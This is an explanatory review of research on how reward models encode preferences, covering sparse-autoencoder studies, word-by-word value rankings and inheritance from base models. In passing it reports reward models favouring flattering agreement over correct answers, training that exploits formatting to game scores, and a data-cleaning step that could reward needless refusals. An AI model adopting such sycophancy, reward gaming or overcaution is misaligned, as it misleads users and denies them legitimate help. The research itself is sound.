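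A large patching effect in the first layers is weak evidence that the model's preferences are located there. The 30.3-point change is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 points between chosen and rejected helpfulness responses. If patching had only made the chosen response look like the rejected one, the change should have been close to that gap. The swap probably produced a combination of internal numbers that ordinary text never produces. The first layers also do basic processing that later layers depend on, so damaging them would disrupt almost any task.

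### Finding safety features with SAFER

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the features a reward model uses to judge safety. They trained reward models from the one-billion and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on vectors from three-quarters of the way through the reward model. They trained it first on general web text and then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data, where a model tends to gather information about the whole sentence.

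To find the relevant features, the researchers added up each feature's strength over all the chosen responses and over all the rejected ones, and calculated

score = (chosen total − rejected total) / (chosen total + rejected total + C)

where C is the average combined total across features. For example, if C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500 = 0.4. A rarely active feature with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 2/104, or about 0.02, so C keeps features with very little data from reaching the top of the list.

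GPT-4o then read examples of text that activated the top-ranked features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. In a check on 500 random features, its rating matched a human's exactly more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2. The researchers kept 32 features rated 5, including ones related to cybercrime, disrespectful language, refusing to give illegal guidance, protecting personal data, and avoiding stereotypes.

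Some of the descriptions don't fit the data. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature is more active in chosen responses. These datasets are meant to favour safe responses, so a feature for harmful content should be more active in rejected ones. A feature for any discussion of harmful subjects, including in refusals, would explain both the description and the score. Conversely, GPT-4o described another feature as emphasising harm avoidance and respect, but it is more active in rejected responses. These errors couldn't be detected from the ratings, because a 5 can mean either unsafe content or a refusal of it.

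The researchers next used the features to choose which training labels to change. They gave each pair a safety score, which is higher when the chosen response has more of the "safe" features and fewer of the "unsafe" ones than the rejected response. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat questions of the RewardBench benchmark after they swapped 5% of the pairs.

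| How they selected pairs to swap | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the reward model's scores | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By the SAE features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping pairs selected by the features lowered safety accuracy but left chat accuracy intact. Swapping just 0.5% of the pairs (about 500) lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1. When GPT-4o-mini selected the pairs directly, swapping 5% left safety at 91.9 and lowered chat to 76.8, so selecting pairs by features captured something that simply asking a small language model did not.

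Like Movva and colleagues' label swaps on LMArena, this is a causal test of the training data. The features identify pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, but the original reward model may not use those features to calculate its scores.

Shi and colleagues also deleted the pairs with the lowest safety scores, assuming their labels were wrong. Deleting 4% raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Deleting random pairs changed it by up to about one point, so the improvement is modest. Some low-scoring pairs look mislabelled, such as one where the chosen response helps someone misuse another person's information. Others look correct. In one, a person asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the chosen response gave writing advice while the rejected one refused to help with poisoning. The pair scored low because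 a refusal counts as safe. Deleting pairs like this could make a reward model favour needless refusals.

In a small experiment inside the reward model, the researchers took a feature that GPT-4o associated with refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence, and multiplied its strength by five. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. In one safety pair examined separately, the chosen response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 while the rejected response's score stayed the same. This is better evidence that the reward model uses the feature, though it covers only one of the 32 features.

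### Building the features into the reward model

SAFER adds an SAE to a finished reward model, which doesn't use it to calculate rewards. In SARM, the design Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the SAE is part of that calculation.

They first trained an SAE on vectors from halfway through a Llama 3 model as it processed about a billion tokens of web text. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the SAE has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then replaced the upper half of the language model with the SAE and gave each feature one weight. The reward is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. Finally, they trained the weights and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the SAE fixed.

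This removes the problem of reconstruction error, because the score depends only on the features. GPT-4o named them from sentences that activated them in the finished model:

| Name given by GPT-4o | Weight (× 10,000) | Part of an activating text |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | "This approach promotes code reusability and modularity" |
| General advice | +7.6 | "This approach promotes code reusability and modularity" |
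| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | "And if you die, don't say I didn't warn you." |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | An offer to steal credit card details |

The signs of the weights are plausible, but the feature names are less certain. The same sentence appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". One example of "ethical considerations" is a polite sign-off, while others concern privacy and equality, so the feature may respond to the careful tone of a chatbot closing a conversation or declining a request. The published examples fit both a feature for ethics and one for polite endings. Its positive weight would suggest that the model had learned a value in the first case, but might reflect a rater quirk in the second.

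A developer can adjust SARM by changing a feature's weight. Zhang and colleagues took the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other responses barely moved as a group. Some change was guaranteed, since raising a weight must change the score wherever the feature is active. The test adds evidence about where this feature is active, but that evidence is incomplete because the comparison group mixed bad responses to safety prompts with responses on every other subject. If the scores of the bad safety responses had also risen, the result for the whole group might not have shown it.

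This design doesn't seem to reduce SARM's accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional eight-billion-parameter Llama reward model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the SAE with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so what the SAE learned from web text helped predict preferences.

The benchmark is little help in choosing how many features a dictionary should have. In tests with a smaller Llama model, dictionaries ranging from 8 to 32 times the length of the vector all scored between 62.5 and 63.9. Very different sets of concepts predicted choices about equally well, as with the 35-dimension and 66-dimension maps of everyday objects.

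Nadaf also multiplied the running total after each layer by w and found that, in Skywork, half of the final gap between two responses appeared only about 90% of the way through the model. But much of the information needed to form a preference can be available by the middle of a model, in a form that w wouldn't detect. SARM scored 62.5 with the SAE after layer 14 of 28, and 62.9 with it after layer 28. SARM's lower layers had further training, however, so they may make this information available earlier than an ordinary reward model does.

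### How much the language model already knows

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged. They used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, public SAE dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For each preference dataset, they selected the 128 features that were active more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. They measured how far each response's vector pointed along these 256 features' directions and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score.

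About 1,000 training pairs were enough for high accuracy. The table gives results for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, along with three alternative inputs to the scoring network.

| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements along the selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Measurements along random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
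| Strengths of the selected SAE features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The whole vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Liu and colleagues did not adjust the language model, so nearly all the information needed to predict these choices was in it before it processed any of the pairs. The scoring network only learned from the pairs which parts of that information to reward. However, the language model was instruction-tuned, so its earlier training may have included other preference data.

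The random directions came within three percentage points of the carefully selected ones in accuracy, because a few hundred measurements of a vector preserve much of its content whichever directions are used. A reward model built from SAE features can therefore be accurate even if the features are not the concepts behind the raters' choices.

Liu and colleagues did find that the selected directions worked slightly better in practice when they used each reward model to filter responses for training a chatbot. On SafeRLHF, for example, the chatbot scored 79.9% when the reward model used the selected directions and 78.7% when it used the whole vector. The researchers suggest that the selected directions are less sensitive to differences between the original pairs and the chatbot's own responses.

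### Style and honesty in "The Anatomy of Alignment"

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment to find which of a chatbot's existing features would have to change to satisfy a set of preferences. They froze two Gemma 2 chatbots, with two and nine billion parameters, and read one layer of each through a Gemma Scope dictionary. They then added a small component that strengthens or weakens features at each token, training it to make the chatbot assign a higher probability per token to chosen responses than to rejected ones.

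The training pairs came from a version of the UltraFeedback dataset labeled by ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Nadaf studied. The results therefore show what a reward model scores highly, including the effects of any biases it has, and are only indirect evidence about human raters.

Ferrao and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 sort the features by their written descriptions. Style features concern things like punctuation, lists, headings and length. "Alignment" features concern ethics, safety and honesty, as well as flattery, violence and refusals. They then switched off the add-on's changes to one category at a time. The table gives the resulting loss. A lower loss means a better fit to the preferences.

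| Condition | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the add-on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Changes to both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New add-on trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style changes undid 58% of the add-on's improvement, while switching off the alignment changes undid 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and 5.5 times as much in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training uses presentation as a stand-in for quality.

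The last row of the table weakens that conclusion for the larger model. When the add-on could not use style features from the start, it still achieved 96% of the original improvement, compared with only 70% for the smaller model. The larger model's first add-on relied on style, but the preferences could be satisfied almost as well without it.

The contrast is also narrower than style versus substance, because accuracy, relevance and knowledge of the subject belong to neither category. If few of the pairs involved ethics or honesty, features for those subjects would have little to contribute. One of the researchers also sorted a sample by hand and found that only about half the features DeepSeek had placed in the alignment category belonged there. Even under the least favourable assumptions about such errors, the researchers estimate that style mattered about 22 times as much per feature as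 alignment in the smaller model and 3 times as much in the larger one.

A more serious problem is that the add-on ruined the chatbots. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 76% to zero. In one example, the smaller model ran its words together without spaces. The add-on may not be the only cause. When the researchers trained the whole smaller chatbot with the same objective, its maths score fell from 53% to 4%, slightly below the 7% it scored with the add-on. But a public version of the larger chatbot trained this way scored 78%. At least in the larger model, the add-on may have exploited punctuation and formatting in a way that ordinary training would not.

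### Looking for a concept chosen in advance

Barez and colleagues recommend probes and similar methods over SAEs when researchers already know which concept they want to find. Reward models illustrate both why this approach is appealing and one way it can go wrong.

Nadaf used contrasting examples to find directions for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging, and compared each with w using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. All six cosines were between 0.25 and 0.34 in Skywork, which is high for vectors with 4,096 entries, but none exceeded 0.08 in ArmoRM.

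Skywork's results include both confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25), which are near opposites. It is more likely that both directions captured some other difference between the example texts, such as overall quality, than that the model rewards both sounding sure and sounding unsure. The toy probe for bullet points had a similar problem when it responded to apologies.

Changing the activations didn't expose the problem. Nadaf added each direction to the model's internal vector and found that the reward rose steadily, by 0.77 points per unit for confidence and 0.71 for hedging. Across the six concepts, these increases were almost exactly proportional to the cosines. The test confirms that the reward depends on the directions, but it can't show that they represent the concepts they're named after. To check the confidence label, a researcher would need new texts that differ in confidence and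 little else.

A probe can also fail to find a preference that a model can learn. Ferrao and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the smaller Gemma model's vectors to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The best of four layers gave 54.75% accuracy, barely above guessing. SparseRM did far better on other datasets, but its task was easier because it compared two responses to the same prompt. Ferrao and colleagues' classifiers judged each response separately, which discards information because the same response can be chosen or rejected depending on what it is compared with.

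### Whether the features are the model's own concepts

Calling an SAE feature a concept that the reward model learned from choices assumes, among other things, that the concept arose during preference training. SARM, SparseRM and *The Anatomy of Alignment* all use dictionaries built before preference training began. Such a dictionary lists concepts that help describe how a language model processes general text. It can show which of these concepts the choices reward, but it has no entry for a concept that preference training created.

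Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that a fixed vocabulary is also an advantage. Researchers can compare different kinds of training using the same dictionary, without wondering whether a difference comes from the dictionary. Liu and colleagues report that Gemma Scope's dictionaries for a pretrained model generalise well to its instruction-tuned version. In SARM, however, a feature's meaning may have drifted because Zhang and colleagues continued to train the layers beneath the fixed SAE, although they named the features only afterwards.

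SAFER partly tests whether a general dictionary is enough. When Shi and colleagues skipped the stage of SAE training that used preference data, swapping the 0.5% of pairs that the features ranked highest lowered safety only to 91.1, compared with 83.1 for the full method. At 5%, the two dictionaries performed almost equally, at 73.8 and 71.8. The extra training helped find the most influential pairs, but this may be because it included more text about safety, so the difference is not evidence that the reward model had formed new concepts. One could test for new concepts by training matching dictionaries on the reward model and its base model with identical texts.

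The dictionary can also divide concepts in misleading ways. Barez and colleagues describe features that duplicate each other and "dead" features, which are almost never active and can make up 10% to 50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for refusals might absorb the apologies that usually accompany them, leaving the "apology" feature inactive in those responses. A researcher who saw a positive weight on "apology" could then wrongly conclude that the reward model rewards apologetic refusals.

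The names given to features are also uncertain. A good test of a name is whether the feature responds similarly when only the wording changes, so a feature that represents honesty should activate to a similar degree on two equally honest versions of a response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that rewording a response without changing its meaning can expose unstable features, and points out that neither SAFER nor SARM addresses this problem.

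Researchers' opinions of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Barez and colleagues call SAEs a standard tool but warn that the tool's failures undermine claims about what features mean, and that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make a dictionary more useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats SAE features as candidates that still need semantic and causal checks. Ferrao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs can produce interpretable features even from untrained language models with random weights. A feature that makes sense to a person may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

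The case for SAEs rests partly on their history. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to vision research in the 1990s, which found that sparse dictionaries learned from natural images resembled the activity of cells in the visual cortex. If a model's vectors are sums of a few underlying features, there is good reason to expect an SAE to recover many of them.

Practical results also suggest that many features capture something real, even when their names are wrong. SARM's SAE clearly outperformed a randomly initialised layer, SAFER's features selected influential pairs more precisely than the reward model's own scores did, and *SteerRM* (2026) uses existing dictionaries to suppress formatting features in reward models. SAFER's top-ranked feature, for instance, can help to find pairs that matter for safety whether it represents harmful content or refusals to produce it. A developer looking for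 bad labels may not need to know which it represents, but anyone studying what the raters valued does.

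## Scoring every word: which values reward models favour and where they come from

Researchers can learn about a reward model by giving it words and comparing the scores. Because words already have meanings, this method doesn't rely on the names researchers give to internal features, which are often doubtful. In 2025, Christian and colleagues scored the entire vocabulary of ten reward models. In 2026, Christian and colleagues used the same method to find out whether reward models' preferences come from the training pairs or from the base model.

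### Exhaustive token search

A Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a Gemma 2 model has about 256,000. The tokens include words, parts of words, emoji, fragments of computer code and text in many languages. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", supplied each token in turn as the whole response, and ranked the tokens by score. This exhaustive token search is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token response.

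Four of the ten models were built on Gemma and six on Llama. The two in this table came from the same developer:

| | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
| Among the lowest | words for murder and rape, slurs, "Hitler" | code such as ".assertFalse", "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

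("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

In 2025 the researchers suggested that the bottom of the Gemma ranking reflected training for harmlessness and the bottom of the Llama ranking reflected training for helpfulness. But they reported in their 2026 paper that the developer trained both models on the same preference data, which undermines that explanation. The contrast more likely comes from another difference between the models, such as the base model.

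### Greatest, best and worst

The researchers repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and compared the scores with a dictionary that rates the emotional tone of words from −5 to +5. For "greatest", scores varied more steeply with tone among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. The same was true of nine models for "best". For "worst", scores varied more steeply among negative words on average, but only five models showed this pattern.

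Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, who pay more attention to an option's good points when choosing what to accept and to its bad points when choosing what to reject. They suggest that asking raters which response is better may leave reward models poor at telling bad responses apart. A simpler possibility is that no negative word is a sensible answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a reward model need not score "sad" and "dreadful" differently. Testing the researchers' suggestion would require realistic harmful responses that differ in severity.

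Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", so the two sets of scores were not simply opposites.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Since positive words are more common in English, the researchers checked whether the effect remained after they controlled for emotional tone:

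| Question | Models that favoured common words | The same, controlling for tone |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

They suspect that this preference comes from the base model, which was trained to predict text and therefore gives common words high probabilities. The evidence for this is strongest for "worst". For "best", tone seems to account for most of the effect.

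### 1.8 million human choices

To compare these rankings with human opinion, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia, with pictures, and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" Their data contained 1,805,124 choices by 12,515 users, covering 7,530 items. The site converts the choices into ratings with the Elo system, developed for chess. The researchers gave the reward models the prompt "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and had them score the name of each item as a response.

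They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, with a range of 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.29 means that the model and the humans put about 65% of pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Some of the largest disagreements concerned physics, technology, sex and race:

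| Item | Human rank | Average rank in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The models mostly ranked emotional and abstract words highest, such as "Happiness", "Hope" and "Imagination". The researchers suggest that a system that learns about value only from language may miss things that matter to people because they have bodies. Humans ranked breathing about 17th, for example, while the models ranked it 321st.

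A correlation of 0.29 doesn't measure how badly the reward models represent their own raters, because EloEverything's users were different people answering a different question. They were also volunteers rather than a representative sample, and they answered while looking at pictures. Some items had appeared in more than 3,000 comparisons and others in only six.

The disagreement among the reward models is easier to interpret, because they were all given the same question. The average correlation between two models was 0.55, which means that on average they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics. Two reward models can both do well on a benchmark and still rank many things differently.

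### Words for groups of people

Like "Black people", other terms for minority groups scored low. In the Llama model in the first table, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the whole vocabulary. In the smaller Gemma model, "blacks" was near the bottom, among words for violent crimes.

Christian and colleagues propose that this is a side effect of training against harmful content. Names of identity groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses in preference data. Suppose a rejected response insults gay people and the chosen one politely declines to. As in the houseplant example, the reward model learns to give the word "homosexuals" a lower score, and the score stays low unless other pairs contain the word in good responses. The researchers point to a similar fault in hate speech detectors, which can flag harmless sentences for containing a word like "Muslim".

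The name of a group tends to score badly as an answer to both the "best thing ever" and "worst thing ever" questions. If a reward model had learned hostility towards the group, the name should score highly as the worst thing ever. When the researchers added each token's "best" and "worst" scores in the smaller Gemma model, "Jews" had the lowest total. "Africans", "Asians" and "Blacks" were close to it, but "Whites" and "Germans" were also in the bottom twenty. This looks more like a penalty for naming any group of people, though the penalty seems larger for minority groups.

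In the terms used earlier, it is a demographic proxy on the text's side. It could still do harm, because a chatbot trained on such scores might avoid mentioning these groups even where they are relevant, which the researchers call "linguistic erasure". One-word answers can't show how likely that is, because they give the reward model no context in which the word would be appropriate. The proposed cause is also untested. Checking it would require counting how often each group's name appears in chosen and rejected responses, then retraining without the imbalance, but developers document their training data poorly.

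### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues ran the 2026 study to find out whether the difference between "freedom" and "love" at the top of the rankings was chance or part of a general difference between models built on Llama and Gemma. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words under two broad concerns. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success", "skills" and "capability", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love", "friends" and "family".

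The researchers tested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the questions about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate, at about 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and the two groups overlapped considerably.

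For the negative questions, the pattern reversed. Llama models ranked communion words relatively high as answers to "the worst thing", and Gemma models did the same with agency words. The reversal is useful evidence because a reward model that gave agency words higher scores in any context would have favoured them for both kinds of question.

The Llama models favour agency only relative to the Gemma models. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

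A second dictionary covers five moral concerns. For the positive questions, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference on care reversed as expected for the negative questions. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way for both kinds of question, so they may reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

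### Tracing the gap to the base models

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models they were built from should have them too. The researchers looked at the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. In the instruction-tuned versions, which reward-model developers usually start from, Llama again ranked agency nouns higher for the positive questions and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions.

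The pretrained models showed the same differences before any instruction tuning, so the differences did not come from earlier preference training. They seem to come from the text the models learned from, or from how the developers selected and processed it.

The researchers also wanted to compare the two models across the whole vocabulary without a dictionary of values. They used a result from the theory of RLHF. When a developer trains a language model on a reward, the ideal outcome is

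new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

where β sets the strength of the training and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that, for a given prompt, the reward is proportional to log(new probability / old probability) plus a constant. One can therefore treat Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, and calculate the reward that would have turned the first into the second.

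The log ratio is unreliable for tokens that neither model would use. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4. The log ratio is log(4), or 1.39. If a meaningless fragment has a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in 100 million in Llama, its log ratio is 9.2, far higher than that of "Freedom".

The researchers' solution was to multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

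score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. "Freedom" now scores 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35, and the fragment scores less than a ten-millionth.

To check the method, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer questions about what the greatest thing is with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". Then they compared it with the original Gemma on nine versions of the question left out of training. When the prompts used the training format, four of the eight formulas they tried, including this one, ranked all ten words in the top ten. With a different format, this formula and one other did best. They chose this one because swapping the two models changes only the signs of the scores. Words related to other moral concerns scored zero, so the formula didn't show changes that the researchers hadn't made. But this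 was an easy test, because the training changed the model so strongly that it answered every test question with one of the ten words.

When the researchers compared the ordinary Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only the double asterisk used for bold type. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

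### Same pairs, different base models

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model. To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a three-billion-parameter Llama and a two-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They repeated the token search after every 1,000 steps of training.

On the Skywork dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the models was widest at the first measurement, then narrowed until about a third of the way through training, when it levelled off without closing. As the models moved towards each other, the Gemma model came to rank agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama model came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

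A likely reason is that few preference pairs contrast love with freedom, since preference datasets consist mostly of long responses to practical requests. The base model's leaning can then persist.

The researchers also trained models on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the amount of data grew, and the choice of dataset made little difference. They estimate that removing most of the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Some developers, including the designers of SARM, use fewer.

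A reward model built on a third base model, a three-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. The gap between the Qwen and Llama reward models did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened. It persisted even with the largest sample of Unified Feedback, 100,000 pairs.

The researchers also found a large gap between two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The gap seems to contradict the estimate of 100,000, but that team used a different method, with an added penalty that preserves the model's ability to generate text and may also preserve the base model's leanings. Training on the same pairs with and without the penalty would show whether it contributes to the gap.

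There are other reasons to treat 100,000 as a rough figure. The researchers tracked the gap with a single question and used fixed random seeds, so it isn't clear how much the result would vary between runs. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training every weight might remove more of the inherited leaning.

These experiments measure how much reward models differ from each other. Nobody asked the raters to choose between love and freedom, so there is no way to tell whether Llama or Gemma is closer to the raters' view.

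### Benchmark rank or base model

One result from the 2025 study seems to count against inheritance. The researchers tried to predict how similar two reward models' token rankings would be from four factors: whether they shared a base model, whether they shared a developer, and how close they were in size and on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each factor was a significant predictor by itself, and a shared base model explained 27% of the variation. When the researchers entered all four together, closeness on the leaderboard accounted for nearly everything, and the effect of the base model was no longer significant at the usual threshold.

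Christian and colleagues reply that the importance of leaderboard rank is unsurprising, because the benchmark measures how well all the models match the same set of preferences. Their best-fitting combination of factors included both leaderboard rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), so they concluded that the base model has an additional effect.

That is weak support, but the regression also couldn't reliably separate the two factors, because it covered only ten models and those close together on the leaderboard nearly always shared a base model. The three large Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, all six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th, and the small Gemma model ranked 31st.

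The controlled training runs avoid this problem because the researchers chose which base model to pair with which data, instead of relying on the pairings found on the leaderboard. The regression also covered the full vocabulary, most of which has nothing to do with values, so the base model could have a small effect on the ranking of 100,000 tokens and still have a consistent effect on a few hundred words about agency and communion.

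### Are these values?

Sorting words with a dictionary involves judgment. The agency and communion dictionary lists many word beginnings instead of whole words. "Win", for example, matches "winter" and "wing" as well as "winner", so the researchers chose suitable completions by hand. They defend the dictionaries on the grounds that experts compiled them and checked them against people's behaviour and self-descriptions. But those checks concerned how people use language, and a word's score in a reward model may mean something else.

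The comparison of the two language models is better evidence because it used no dictionary, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's decision about which words belong to agency. "Freedom" and "Love" still fell near opposite ends of the vocabulary.

A high score for "love" is only indirect evidence of a value that raters would endorse. "Love" is a conventional answer to a question about the greatest thing in the world, and a language model could learn that convention from songs and greetings cards. A reward model built from it might inherit the convention but not favour communion when scoring advice about whether to move abroad for a job or stay near one's parents. Scoring pairs of equally good answers to such questions, one stressing independence and the other relationships, would test this directly.

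### From single words to longer responses

Reward models learn from conversations, and a one-token response is unlike almost anything in their training data. Unusual prompts can change their scores a great deal. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 on questions about utilitarian judgments when the template was unlike normal chat data, and between 0.69 and 0.79 with a different template.

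Christian and colleagues reply that their results held across 54 prompts and that a search for longer responses in the 2025 study produced similar patterns. The 54 prompts are a limited check because they all reword one question, using phrases such as "the best thing in the world" and "the greatest thing of all time".

The search for longer responses used a technique developed for finding jailbreaks, which starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them to raise or lower the score. As with single tokens, strings of code scored badly and "love" and "life" scored well. One of the best short answers was "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, which scored 9.0, compared with about 4.6 for the word alone. Longer responses that called the question subjective also scored well, especially when the question asked for the "worst". The researchers report these searches only for the small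 Gemma model, so it's unclear whether the difference between Gemma and Llama carries over to longer responses.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence from a different task in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They studied how chatbots balance honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted, and the chatbot picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, they estimated how much weight each chatbot gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing to be informative or kind.

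The researchers trained eight chatbots, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two training methods. The Qwen chatbots gave more weight to being informative than the Llama ones, regardless of dataset or method. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the two families did not converge. The datasets also had an effect. UltraFeedback, for example, made both families more informative than HH-RLHF did. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses a similar crossed design to study reasoning errors in language models, since a bias from pretraining should persist when the later training data change.

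The work on politeness supports the general claim that a starting model has a lasting effect, but not the simpler idea that each model family has one consistent set of values. The Qwen chatbots generally gave less weight to kindness than the Llama ones, whereas the Qwen reward model favoured words about relationships. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and model sizes differ, but someone who knew only the word scores might have expected the Qwen chatbots to give kindness more weight.

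Further evidence of inheritance is that reward models rank responses from language models in their own family slightly higher on average, according to an earlier finding cited in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026). The choice of base model also affects chatbot training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a chatbot's performance dropped significantly when its reward model was built from a different base model, and that training the two on mismatched prompts had a similar effect.

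## Experiments on length, flattery and style

Researchers study ordinary responses instead of single words by editing one property of a response, holding the rest as constant as they can, and measuring how the score changes. This can show whether long responses score higher because of their length itself or because they are also better.

Researchers raised this concern before the method existed. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues documented that longer responses tend to win in preference datasets, that reward models score them higher, and that training on those scores makes chatbots wordier. The same year, Sharma and colleagues reported that reward models often score a response that agrees with the user above a correct one.

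### Editing one property at a time

Suppose a language model rewrites a plain answer about the yellowing houseplant as a bulleted list, and its score rises from 2 to 5. The model may also have fixed a clumsy sentence. To check, the researcher has the model rewrite the list as a paragraph. If the new paragraph scores 4, rewriting alone added 2 points and the bullets added 1.

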